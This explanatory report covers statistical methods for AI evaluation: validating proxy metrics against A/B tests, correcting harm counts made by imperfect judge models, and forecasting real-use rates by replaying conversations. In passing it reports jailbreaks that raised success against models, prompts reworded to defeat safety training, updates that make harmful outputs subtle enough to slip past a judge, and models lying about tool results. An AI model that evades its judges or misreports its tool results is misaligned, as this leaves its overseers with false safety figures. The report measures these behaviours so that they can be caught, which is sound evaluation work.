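Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a company can adopt a change to an AI product based on a test score, without first running an A/B test. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. His example is an imaginary customer-support agent. The proxy is the share of sampled replies that a judge marks as correctly resolving the customer's problem. The outcome is the share of problems actually resolved, without a transfer to a human or another contact within seven days.

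The company first needs a log of past changes that records how much the proxy changed and how much the outcome changed in an A/B test. Technology companies already keep such logs, and *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses them to find the best weighted combination of several proxies. One past change is not enough to distinguish the general relationship from the peculiarities of that change. Schultzberg's example uses 200 past changes. He also assumes that the next change comes from the same population as those in the log, which he calls the strongest assumption in his paper.

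Next, the company must allow for noise. Both numbers come from limited samples, and the random error makes the link look weaker than it is:

observed squared correlation = proxy reliability × outcome reliability × true squared correlation

Here reliability is the share of the variance in the measured effects that reflects real differences between the changes. In the example, the real effects on the proxy have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so the reliability is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. For the outcome, the real variance and the noise are both 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true squared correlation is 0.6, the company will observe a squared correlation of about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and might abandon a useful proxy.

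The correction subtracts the noise variances, which the experiments report, from the measured variances before calculating the correlation. In the example, the squared covariance of the two effects is 0.216. Dividing it by the product of the measured variances (5 × 0.18) gives a squared correlation of 0.24, while dividing it by the product of the corrected variances (4 × 0.09) gives 0.6. The covariance needs no correction as long as the errors in the two measurements are unrelated.

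Schultzberg tested the method on simulated logs of 200 changes with a true squared correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. The uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected one was too high by 0.03. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17, so even 200 changes give only a rough estimate of the squared correlation.

Two common practices can make the corrected figure far too high. One is measuring the proxy and the outcome on the same conversations, because a lucky sample then improves both. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected figure averaged 0.98 for a true value of 0.6. The other is running A/B tests only on changes that had already done well on the proxy. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the corrected figure is then an apparently perfect 1 when the true value is 0.6. The correction also can't remove the bias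 of a judge that makes more mistakes on one version's outputs than on the other's.

Finally, the company sets a threshold for acting on the proxy alone. Under Schultzberg's assumption that the effects follow a normal distribution, the figures in the example give the following prediction, in percentage points:

expected change in outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (change in proxy − 0.5)

The 0.05 and 0.5 are the average changes in the log, and 0.093 is a conversion factor for changes. If the proxy rises by 2.94 points, the expected gain in resolved problems is 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. That leaves a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or negative. A company that accepts a 10% risk can therefore adopt any change that raises the proxy by at least 2.94 points and reject any that lowers it by at least 3.02. It should A/B test everything in between.

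This rule decides only about a fifth of cases, with 14% of changes qualifying for adoption and 6% for rejection. If the true squared correlation were 0.3, the threshold for adoption would rise to 4.84 points, and only 2.6% of changes would reach it. Doubling the proxy's standard error from 1 to 2 points would similarly raise the threshold from 2.94 to 5.18 points.

These thresholds assume that the company knows the true relationship. Schultzberg estimated it from simulated logs of changes, aiming for an error rate of at most 5%, but the real rate exceeded 5% for a fifth of the logs with 100 changes and 6% of those with 400. Even a sound rule needs checking later. A company that stops running A/B tests on the changes it adopts no longer sees their outcomes, so Schultzberg advises continuing to test a random share of them.

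### Results from real products

Schultzberg applied the method to headline experiments from Upworthy, a US media site that had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. The proxy was a language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how clearly each headline showed what readers would get. The outcome was how often readers clicked. He excluded tests with too few views and tests from a period when the randomisation had failed, which left 183 comparisons, each from a different experiment.

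The reliabilities were 0.93 for the proxy and 0.74 for the outcome, so noise could reduce the squared correlation between them by only about a third. Even after correction for noise, the squared correlation was 0.023. At a 10% risk, a headline would have to gain 134 points on the 100-point scale before an editor could adopt it without an A/B test. That gain is impossible, so the rule requires a test for every headline.

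We can't conclude much about test scores in general from this result, because Schultzberg deliberately chose a proxy that measures something other than the outcome. A clear headline may even give readers less reason to click. But the experiment does show that measuring a proxy precisely cannot make up for a weak link to the outcome, and that the method detects the weak link instead of producing a conversion that looks certain but is meaningless.

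Other companies have found stronger links. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 (a squared correlation of about 0.45) between a language model's overall scores for product strategies and the results of A/B tests. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at the bank Nubank. The two versions that most reduced the failure rate in offline tests, by about 20 to 25 percentage points, also raised customer satisfaction the most, by 37 points. A version with almost no offline improvement barely changed satisfaction.

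This evidence is encouraging but weaker than a log of 200 separate changes. The versions of the Nubank agent built on one another, and the team had used the same offline scores to drop unpromising versions before they reached customers. Gupta and colleagues also report no correction for noise.

Their results for other agents suggest that the conversion differs widely between uses. For an agent that helps customers with overdue debts, failures fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40. For an agent that handles questions about credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by about 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. Satisfaction therefore rose by roughly 11 points for each point drop in failures with the first agent, and by less than half a point with the second. Each agent had its own failure criteria, so a point does not mean the same thing for both, and a conversion factor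 from one can't be relied on for the other.

### Combining unrelated kinds of change

Schultzberg shows that analysing different kinds of changes together can create a link between the proxy and the outcome where none exists. A company may be tempted to do this when it has only a few changes of each kind. Suppose that its prompt edits lower both measures by 3 points on average, and its model upgrades raise both by 3. Within each group, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so the squared correlation is 0. Analysing the groups together would still produce a positive correlation, because their averages differ.

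In the combined data, the distance between the groups adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance. The squared correlation becomes

9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The proxy still can't predict which prompt edit will help, even though it now looks excellent. It can only distinguish prompt edits from model upgrades, which the company could already do.

In a more realistic simulation, Schultzberg combined one group with a true squared correlation of 0.72 and another with 0.02. The combined value was 0.27, which is inaccurate for both groups. When he applied the rule based on the combined groups to the second group, with a target error rate of 5%, 10.6% of the adopted changes were mistakes. Under a rule based on the second group alone, the required gain would have been 13.5 points, and every change would have gone to an A/B test.

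Comparing very different AI models is an extreme form of this error. More capable models tend to score higher on many benchmarks and also to please users more, so the two can correlate strongly across models. That correlation is weak evidence about whether a small change to one model will help.

Schultzberg proposes defining the groups before looking at the results, then checking whether the slope is the same in each group and whether the fitted line predicts changes it was not fitted on. These checks can miss a division that nobody has recorded. In one simulation, an unrecorded fifth of the changes followed a different pattern. The estimated squared correlation was about right, but 26% of the adopted changes were mistakes, against a target of 10%.

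Narrow groups avoid the false link but leave little data. When Schultzberg divided the headline comparisons into ten groups by wording, each group had only 9 to 27 comparisons, too few to confirm or rule out a link in any of them. This is even harder for a developer who releases a few models a year and changes the training data, the safeguards and the product at the same time.

### Harms with few or no recorded outcomes

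Schultzberg's study and the other product studies measured product metrics such as clicks and resolved problems, not injuries, financial losses to victims or attacks. Their results therefore don't show how well a safety score predicts harm. Their reasoning still applies to safeguards. A claim that a safeguard reduces harm needs evidence from comparable past changes, and noise and mixed groups distort that evidence as they do in product studies.

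Rare harms make the noise much worse. Suppose a chatbot contributes to one injury per 100,000 conversations, and an A/B test covers a million conversations with each version. Each version will then contribute to about 10 injuries, and the difference between the two will have a noise variance of about 20. If the true effects of different safeguards have a standard deviation of 2 injuries, their variance is 4 and the outcome's reliability is 4 / (4 + 20), or about 0.17, so even a perfect proxy would show a squared correlation of only about 0.17 with the outcome.

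The correction could in principle recover the true value, but it would have to subtract 20 from a measured variance of about 24, so a small error would change the result a lot. Even at lower noise, with twice the variance of the real effects, the corrected estimates in Schultzberg's simulations were typically off by 0.24 when the true squared correlation was 0.2.

To raise the outcome's reliability to 0.5, as in the support example, the developer would need 5 million conversations with each version. A log of 200 changes would require 2 billion conversations. The largest services may have that much traffic, but they would also have to find out about injuries that happen after the conversation ends and give some users versions that might be more dangerous.

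An evaluator could get around this by using a more common intermediate outcome, such as harmful replies in real use. They could test whether changes in the benchmark score predict changes in the number of those replies, and look for separate evidence that fewer harmful replies mean fewer injuries. But each link adds uncertainty. If both links are linear, their errors are unrelated and each has a squared correlation of 0.6, the squared correlation between benchmark score and injuries is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The correlation can be weaker or even change direction if the safeguard stops the wrong replies, as with the disguised requests.

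Another approach is to use the relationship found in a study that did measure the outcome. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) covers the case in medicine where an earlier trial recorded both the surrogate (the proxy) and the outcome, but a new one records only the surrogate. It estimates the risk that the new treatment improves the surrogate while harming patients. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) extends this approach to several completed studies and allows the relationship to differ between them in more complicated ways. The method it builds on also calculates how much the surrogate must improve to keep the risk of harm low.

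For AI, this could work for harms such as fraud, if developers or banks measured losses in a few large experiments. It can't work for a harm that has never happened, such as a biological attack carried out with an AI system's help, because no study has measured how the proxy relates to that harm. An evaluator could assume that the relationship resembles the one for some lesser harm, but could not check the assumption. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) similarly concludes that when language models replace human participants in experiments, the assumptions are hardest to justify where the replacement would be most useful.

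The acceptable risk also has to change. A 10% chance of being wrong may be reasonable for a support agent, but few people would accept it for a safeguard against serious injury. Under Schultzberg's formula, lowering the risk to 1% in the support example requires a gain of about 5.4 points, which only about 1.5% of changes would reach. His rule also counts every worsening as the same mistake, whether it means one fewer resolved ticket or a thousand fewer. Someone deciding about harm needs to know how much worse things could get, as well as whether they could get worse.

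The largest difference is in what to do when the proxy isn't good enough. Schultzberg recommends running an A/B test, as the heart researchers in effect did when they compared the drugs with a placebo and counted deaths. Nobody can run such a test for a biological attack. A developer can still report that a safeguard reduced the number of usable answers to dangerous questions, and may have good reason to install it if its drawbacks are small. But the developer has no data to calculate how many attacks it will prevent.

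## Correcting counts made by an imperfect automated judge

Many safety scores are counts of outputs that a judge model flagged as harmful. Most evaluations therefore first need to convert the number of flagged outputs into the number that are actually harmful. This conversion is also the easiest to calibrate, because people can read some of the outputs and see where the judge went wrong.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

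A judge flags an output in one of two situations. Either the output is harmful and the judge catches it, or the output is harmless and the judge raises a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it passes, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

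true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate.

Suppose a judge flags 6% of 5,000 outputs. People have also labelled 300 other outputs, 100 of them harmful and 200 harmless. The judge flagged 90 of the harmful ones (a sensitivity of 0.90) and passed 194 of the harmless ones (a specificity of 0.97). The corrected rate is

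(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 3.4%

Of the 300 flags, about 145 are false alarms. The judge classifies 97% of outputs correctly, but its raw count overstates the number of harmful outputs by almost three quarters.

A judge can therefore agree closely with people and still count badly if its two kinds of error don't cancel out. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used a judge to count how often language models recommended products and films that were in a given catalogue. The judge made 24 errors on 201 items, but 16 were in one direction and 8 in the other, so they partly cancelled and its rate was off by only 4 percentage points. How much the errors cancel depends on the mix of items, so the same judge could be far off on a different mix.

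The 3.4% is uncertain because the sensitivity and specificity come from samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance:

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *h*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Here *f* is the flagged rate, *h* the corrected rate, *a* the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. The judge scored *n* outputs, and people labelled *m*₀ harmless outputs and *m*₁ harmful ones. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 6.2%. The specificity estimate accounts for 92% of the variance, and the sensitivity estimate for less than 1%. With Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, the interval runs from 0 to 5.9%.

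If the judge had wrongly flagged 10 of the 200 harmless outputs instead of 6, its specificity would be 0.95 and the corrected rate would fall by two thirds, to 1.2%.

Some readers only need to know whether the rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate the judge would flag at that limit, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in all three estimates. For a limit of 5% harmful outputs, the judge in the example would flag about 7.4%. With a 5% risk of wrongly approving a model, the margin is about 2 percentage points, so the model passes only if the judge flags less than 5.4%. The judge flagged 6%, so the evaluator can't certify that the true rate is below 5%, even though the best estimate is 3.4%.

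### Sizing the labelled sample

Specificity matters because most outputs are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many flags. If only 0.1% of outputs were harmful, the judge in the example would flag about 3.1% of outputs, and 97% of those flags would be false alarms. To estimate a rate this low to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 590,000 harmless outputs. With a specificity of 0.999, they would still have to label about 19,000. For rare harms, improving the judge can save far more labeling work than refining the statistics.

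In the original example, narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 3,700 harmless labels, or about 1,550 if the judge scored 50,000 outputs instead of 5,000. Since running a judge costs little, an evaluator should usually score as many outputs as possible before paying for more labels.

The split between harmful and harmless labels matters less. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting about ten of each first and using the judge's errors on them to choose the split. In the example, their rule gives roughly nine harmless labels for each harmful one, which narrows the margin from 2.7 points to 2.4 with the same 300 labels.

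Nobody knows which outputs are harmful until people read them, so evaluators often use the judge's verdicts to choose which outputs people will label. This makes the judge's apparent sensitivity misleading. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 100 responses that a judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed. They found 112 unsafe responses, and the judge's verdicts matched their labels on 93% of the 200. These figures imply that 13 of the 100 passed responses were unsafe and one of the 100 flagged responses was safe.

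In this sample, the judge caught 99 of 112 unsafe responses, a sensitivity of 88%. But if it had flagged only 10% of all responses, the true rate of unsafe responses would be 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13, or about 22%, and the judge's sensitivity would be only about 46%. The paper calls its harm rates mild underestimates, which would be right if the judge had flagged about half of all responses but badly wrong at 10%. An evaluator who samples by verdict has to weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of all responses.

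### Prediction-powered inference

Another method doesn't require estimating sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the outputs under study, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample:

estimate = flagged rate overall − (flagged rate in sample − harmful rate in sample)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of all outputs. People read a random sample of 300 and find 11 harmful (3.7%), while the judge flagged 20 of the same 300 (6.7%). The judge overcounts by 3 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all outputs is 6% − 3% = 3%.

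A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = harmful rate in sample + weight × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in sample)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human count. The worse the judge, the closer the best weight is to 0. In the example, the best weight is about 0.48, which gives an estimate of 3.3%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive variances for both versions in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The table uses their formulas and Lee and colleagues' formula to compare ways of allocating 300 labels when the true rate is 3.4% and the judge has scored 5,000 outputs. The margins are rough because a random sample of 300 would contain only about ten harmful outputs.

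| Method | Outputs labelled | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 100 harmful, 200 harmless | ±2.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 300 at random | ±2.4 |
| Human labels alone | 300 at random | ±2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 300 at random | ±2.1 |
| PPI++ | 300 at random | ±1.6 |

Here the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge than to use the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues derive when this happens. For a judge that correctly labels about 95% of harmful outputs and 95% of harmless ones, the correction beats using human labels alone only if more than about 6% of outputs are harmful, even if the judge scores unlimited outputs.

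The Rogan–Gladen correction works with a labelled sample containing any mix of harmful and harmless outputs, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as in the test. Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that represents the outputs under study. On an old labelled set in which half the outputs were harmful, the judge in the example would undercount harmful outputs by 3.5 percentage points. Applying that error to the new outputs with this method would raise the estimate to 9.5%, when the true rate is 3.4%.

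The labelled sample doesn't have to be a simple random one. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes extensions in which some kinds of output are more likely to be labelled than others. Many of these extensions require the evaluator to know the labelling probabilities, and every kind of output must have a real chance of selection.

### Bias, coverage and interval width

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction in simulations with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7, using 1,000 judged items and 200 labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true values where the judge's errors cancelled out.

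The researchers then estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots' answers in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. The raw estimates were biased for all six. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone on this task, though one was on an easier benchmark.

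Chen and colleagues found a clear advantage for PPI++. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, with two judges and three pairs of models, and labelled a random 10% of each dataset, or roughly 40 to 50 votes. All their corrected intervals aimed for 90% coverage:

| Method | Average interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points | Slightly above 90% |
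| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points | Close to 90% |

An interval 96 points wide on a scale from 0 to 100 is useless, even if its coverage is good. The judges were poor (*J* between 0.14 and 0.46), and the correction divides by *J*, which magnifies every error. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. With only 20 labels, the correction also had considerable bias.

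These results favour PPI++ when people can label a random sample of the current outputs. Chen and colleagues do not establish what happens when the share of harmful outputs differs between the labelled sample and the test. Lee and colleagues found the Rogan–Gladen correction more reliable in that case. An evaluator who only has an older labelled set may therefore have to accept the wider interval that the Rogan–Gladen correction gives.

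### Negative rates and zero flags

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a negative rate whenever the share of outputs the judge flags is below its estimated false-alarm rate. If the judge in the example had flagged 2% of outputs, the corrected rate would be −1.1%, with an interval from −3.9% to 1.6%. A true rate can't be negative, so the estimated specificity is probably too low for these outputs.

Ravikumar had only three labelled examples of recommended films that were missing from the catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates for films were below zero, and Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main results.

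When the corrected rate is negative, it is better to cut the interval off at zero, as Lee and colleagues do, and report "0 to 1.6%". Reporting only "0%" would suggest that the evaluator had shown the harm to be absent. The evaluator should also check that the harmless labels come from similar outputs and, if possible, collect more of them.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate, sensitivity and specificity together, choosing the combination that best explains all the labels and flags. It avoids negative rates by allowing only true rates between 0 and 1, and it keeps the judge's error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. With a flagged rate of 2%, this method would tend to raise the estimated specificity. The estimate varies less when there are few labels, but it is biased if the ranges are wrong.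 In the paper's tests, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when the method also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

No formula can correct the count if the automated check never flags the harm. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The automated check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. With a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the correction becomes 0/0, which is compatible with any true rate.

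In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check failed a conversation only for technical errors such as a missing reply. Evaluators should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole system that produces the count, including the step that converts the judge's output into a flag.

### Reusing one calibration sample across models

Labelling is expensive, so it is tempting to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to every model. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on each model's outputs. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error when it is not. For a true harm rate *h*, it is

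[*h* × change in sensitivity − (1 − *h*) × change in specificity] / *J*

where *J* comes from the original calibration. In the example, if the judge's specificity is two points lower on a new model, the corrected rate will be 2.2 points too high. Two points less sensitivity would make it less than 0.1 points too low.

A judge's accuracy can vary much more than this. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Applying the same correction to every agent would underrate one that succeeds by working slowly and carefully. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, a shared correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts.

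Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case with real answers in which correcting the judges' scores made a comparison between two models less accurate. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but the raw scores from two judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the scores with shared calibration widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and neither interval included zero.

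The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (*J* = 0.38 and 0.53). Calibrating separately for each model removed the false certainty, but with one judge the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference in *J* and its interval. A clear difference rules out shared calibration, but shared calibration can still mislead when there is no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind when the models were practically tied.

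Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit. People label some of each agent's outputs, chosen with known probabilities, and the evaluator uses these labels to correct that agent's score. In the simulated comparison, this kept the bias below 0.3 points. The evaluator should fix the number of labels in advance or use intervals designed for repeated checking. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every output, the intervals contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of simulated runs.

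### Judge bias between two versions

The judge's errors can distort a comparison between two versions of a system. If the judge is equally accurate on both, the apparent difference is the true difference multiplied by *J*, so it is too small but in the right direction. If the judge is less accurate on one version, the direction can reverse.

Schultzberg works through this with the support agent described earlier. The judge here looks for correct replies, so its sensitivity is the share of correct replies that it passes. The old version is correct 63% of the time and the new one 65%, a true gain of 2 points. The specificity is 0.95 for both, but the sensitivity is 0.90 for the old version and 0.87 for the new one. The judge then passes

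old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

Because the judge's sensitivity is three points lower, a gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Testing more replies would make the estimate more precise but leave the bias in place. To find the bias, people have to label replies from both versions, ideally without knowing which version wrote them.

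The same problem can make a safeguard appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose that 5% of outputs are harmful both before and after an update, but the update makes harmful outputs subtler, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60. If its specificity stays at 0.97, the flagged rate drops from 7.35% to 5.85%, and the developer would report that harmful outputs had fallen by about a fifth.

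A judge can also miss more harmful responses in some languages than in others. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares a judge's labels for the same responses before and after translation into English. For requests in Igbo and Swahili, the judge labeled more responses harmful after translation. Translation may have changed the meaning of some responses, but a model that replies in Igbo more often could still look safer because the judge misses more harmful responses in Igbo.

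### Disputed human labels

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this openly, assuming that people agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. How reasonable that is depends on the question and the instructions. The human labels were clearly a better standard than the judges in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026). Two people using the same written criteria agreed on 182 of 183 labels for unsafe responses. Two judge models, compared with the final human labels for 185 responses, raised six and seven false alarms, and each missed one unsafe response.

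Agreement is lower on other material. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models disagreed on the safety labels of 10% to 20% of the examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. It cites earlier studies as reason to expect more disagreement among people. Experts also disagree. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, describe two experiments at the AI conference NeurIPS, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Judging a paper's merit is harder than recognising a bomb recipe, but people may disagree just as much about whether medical or political advice is harmful.

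A few disputed labels can change the corrected rate a lot. In the original example, the judge flagged six of the 200 outputs that people had labelled harmless. If a stricter reader considered four of those six harmful, the specificity would rise to 0.99 and the corrected rate from 3.4% to 5.6%. The statistical interval doesn't include this uncertainty, since it covers only the variation between samples labelled in the same way.

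Additional labellers can correct careless mistakes, but they can't settle what "harmful" means. If labellers disagree because they define it differently, the evaluator can calculate the rate under a strict and a lenient definition and report both rates with their criteria. Any estimate of the resulting injuries should then be calculated from each rate.

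## Converting test results into rates in real use

Even a perfectly judged test gives a rate only for its own prompts. To estimate the rate in real use, an evaluator can weight the test result by how common the tested requests are, or replay real conversations through the new model. For behaviours too rare to appear in a test, the evaluator can extrapolate from how close the model came to them.

### Weighting by exposure

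Yu and colleagues propose a simple conversion:

rate in real use = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real messages that make such a request. In their example, the refusal rates come from the benchmark *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The prevalences come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of about a million conversations collected by offering free, anonymous access to OpenAI's models.

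Yu and colleagues' main table contains an error. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, it gives rates of 1.15% for violence and 0.12% for sexual content, but the inputs printed beside them multiply to about 0.15% and 0.9%. The appendix, which has consistent figures for 20 models, shows that the main table gives each of these two categories the other's refusal rate and product. The latest version of the paper still has the error, so the table below uses the appendix's refusal rates.

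| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused requests per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the results differ by a factor of about 1,000, mostly because of prevalence.

Weighting by prevalence can also change which model looks safer when results are combined across categories. It doesn't change the ranking within a single category, because the same prevalence applies to every model. Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on average over the four categories, and a small Llama 3 model refused 83%. But Opus refused only 69% of requests for sexual content, the most common kind, while the Llama model refused 80%. Over all four categories, the formula gives a total of about 20,000 unrefused requests per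 million messages for Opus and 13,700 for Llama.

The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's, but the two sets of prompts differ a lot. Language models drafted AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts and people edited them. Zeng and colleagues also reworded some in uncommon dialects or with appeals to authority, to make them more effective against safety training. The prevalences are based on messages from real users that an automated filter flagged. Some of these users pasted in jailbreaks found online, and the seven most common jailbreaks worked in 16% to 71% of uses. Prompts in the same category can also differ. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" included both operational planning and role-play.

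A model that doesn't refuse a request also doesn't always give a harmful answer. Zeng and colleagues' judge sorts replies into refusals, help with the risky request, and ambiguous replies in between, and the term "1 − refusal rate" includes the ambiguous ones. The formula leaves out harmful answers to harmless requests.

WildChat includes the chatbots' replies, so the formula can be roughly checked against them. For the version of GPT-3.5 that handled 46% of the conversations, the formula's results for the four categories add up to 3.3% of messages. The filter flagged 5.2% of replies across all versions. The two figures are fairly close for such a simple formula, but they count different things, and the prevalences came from the same conversations as the replies.

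The result could be far off for a different service. The same filter flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had chosen to share. Zhao and colleagues note that WildChat's anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a service that requires registration. With ShareGPT's prevalences, the table's figure for sexual content would fall from 11,500 to about 155 and the figure for violence from 1,200 to about 91, which would shrink the gap between them from about tenfold to less than twofold. An evaluator should therefore measure prevalence on the service being evaluated or, failing that, report the result for several datasets.

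### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to real conversations doesn't have to estimate the two factors separately. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI uses to measure the rate directly:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
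2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a judge model label the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, have the same judge label the new model's real replies, and compare the two rates.

Because the conversations are real, they contain harmful requests in their natural proportions and wording, and models are much less likely to recognise them as tests.

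Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. They left out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the rates may not hold in those cases.

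The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. They had registered a first set before the release, but improved the method and replaced the forecasts about six weeks later. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The comparison in step 4 shows only how well the method predicts the judge's labels, which still need correcting for the judge's errors.

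### Accuracy of the replay forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual hard-prompt tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine of the categories, giving 27 changes over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), while the hard-prompt tests correctly predicted seven (54%).

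Three of the hard-prompt tests' six wrong predictions were about extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the tests predicted no change. Without extremism, replay's lead was much smaller, with nine of ten cases right against seven for the hard-prompt tests. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the hard-prompt tests nine times.

Replay also predicts the rate itself. OpenAI reports in its summary of *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

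That correlation is less impressive than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and even a crude forecast can tell the common kinds from the rare ones. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

The study's main registered test also found no overall gain over assuming that the rate would stay the same. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. So replay helps most where the rate changes a lot, but an evaluator learns which categories those are only after release.

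The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Observed | Replay forecast | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
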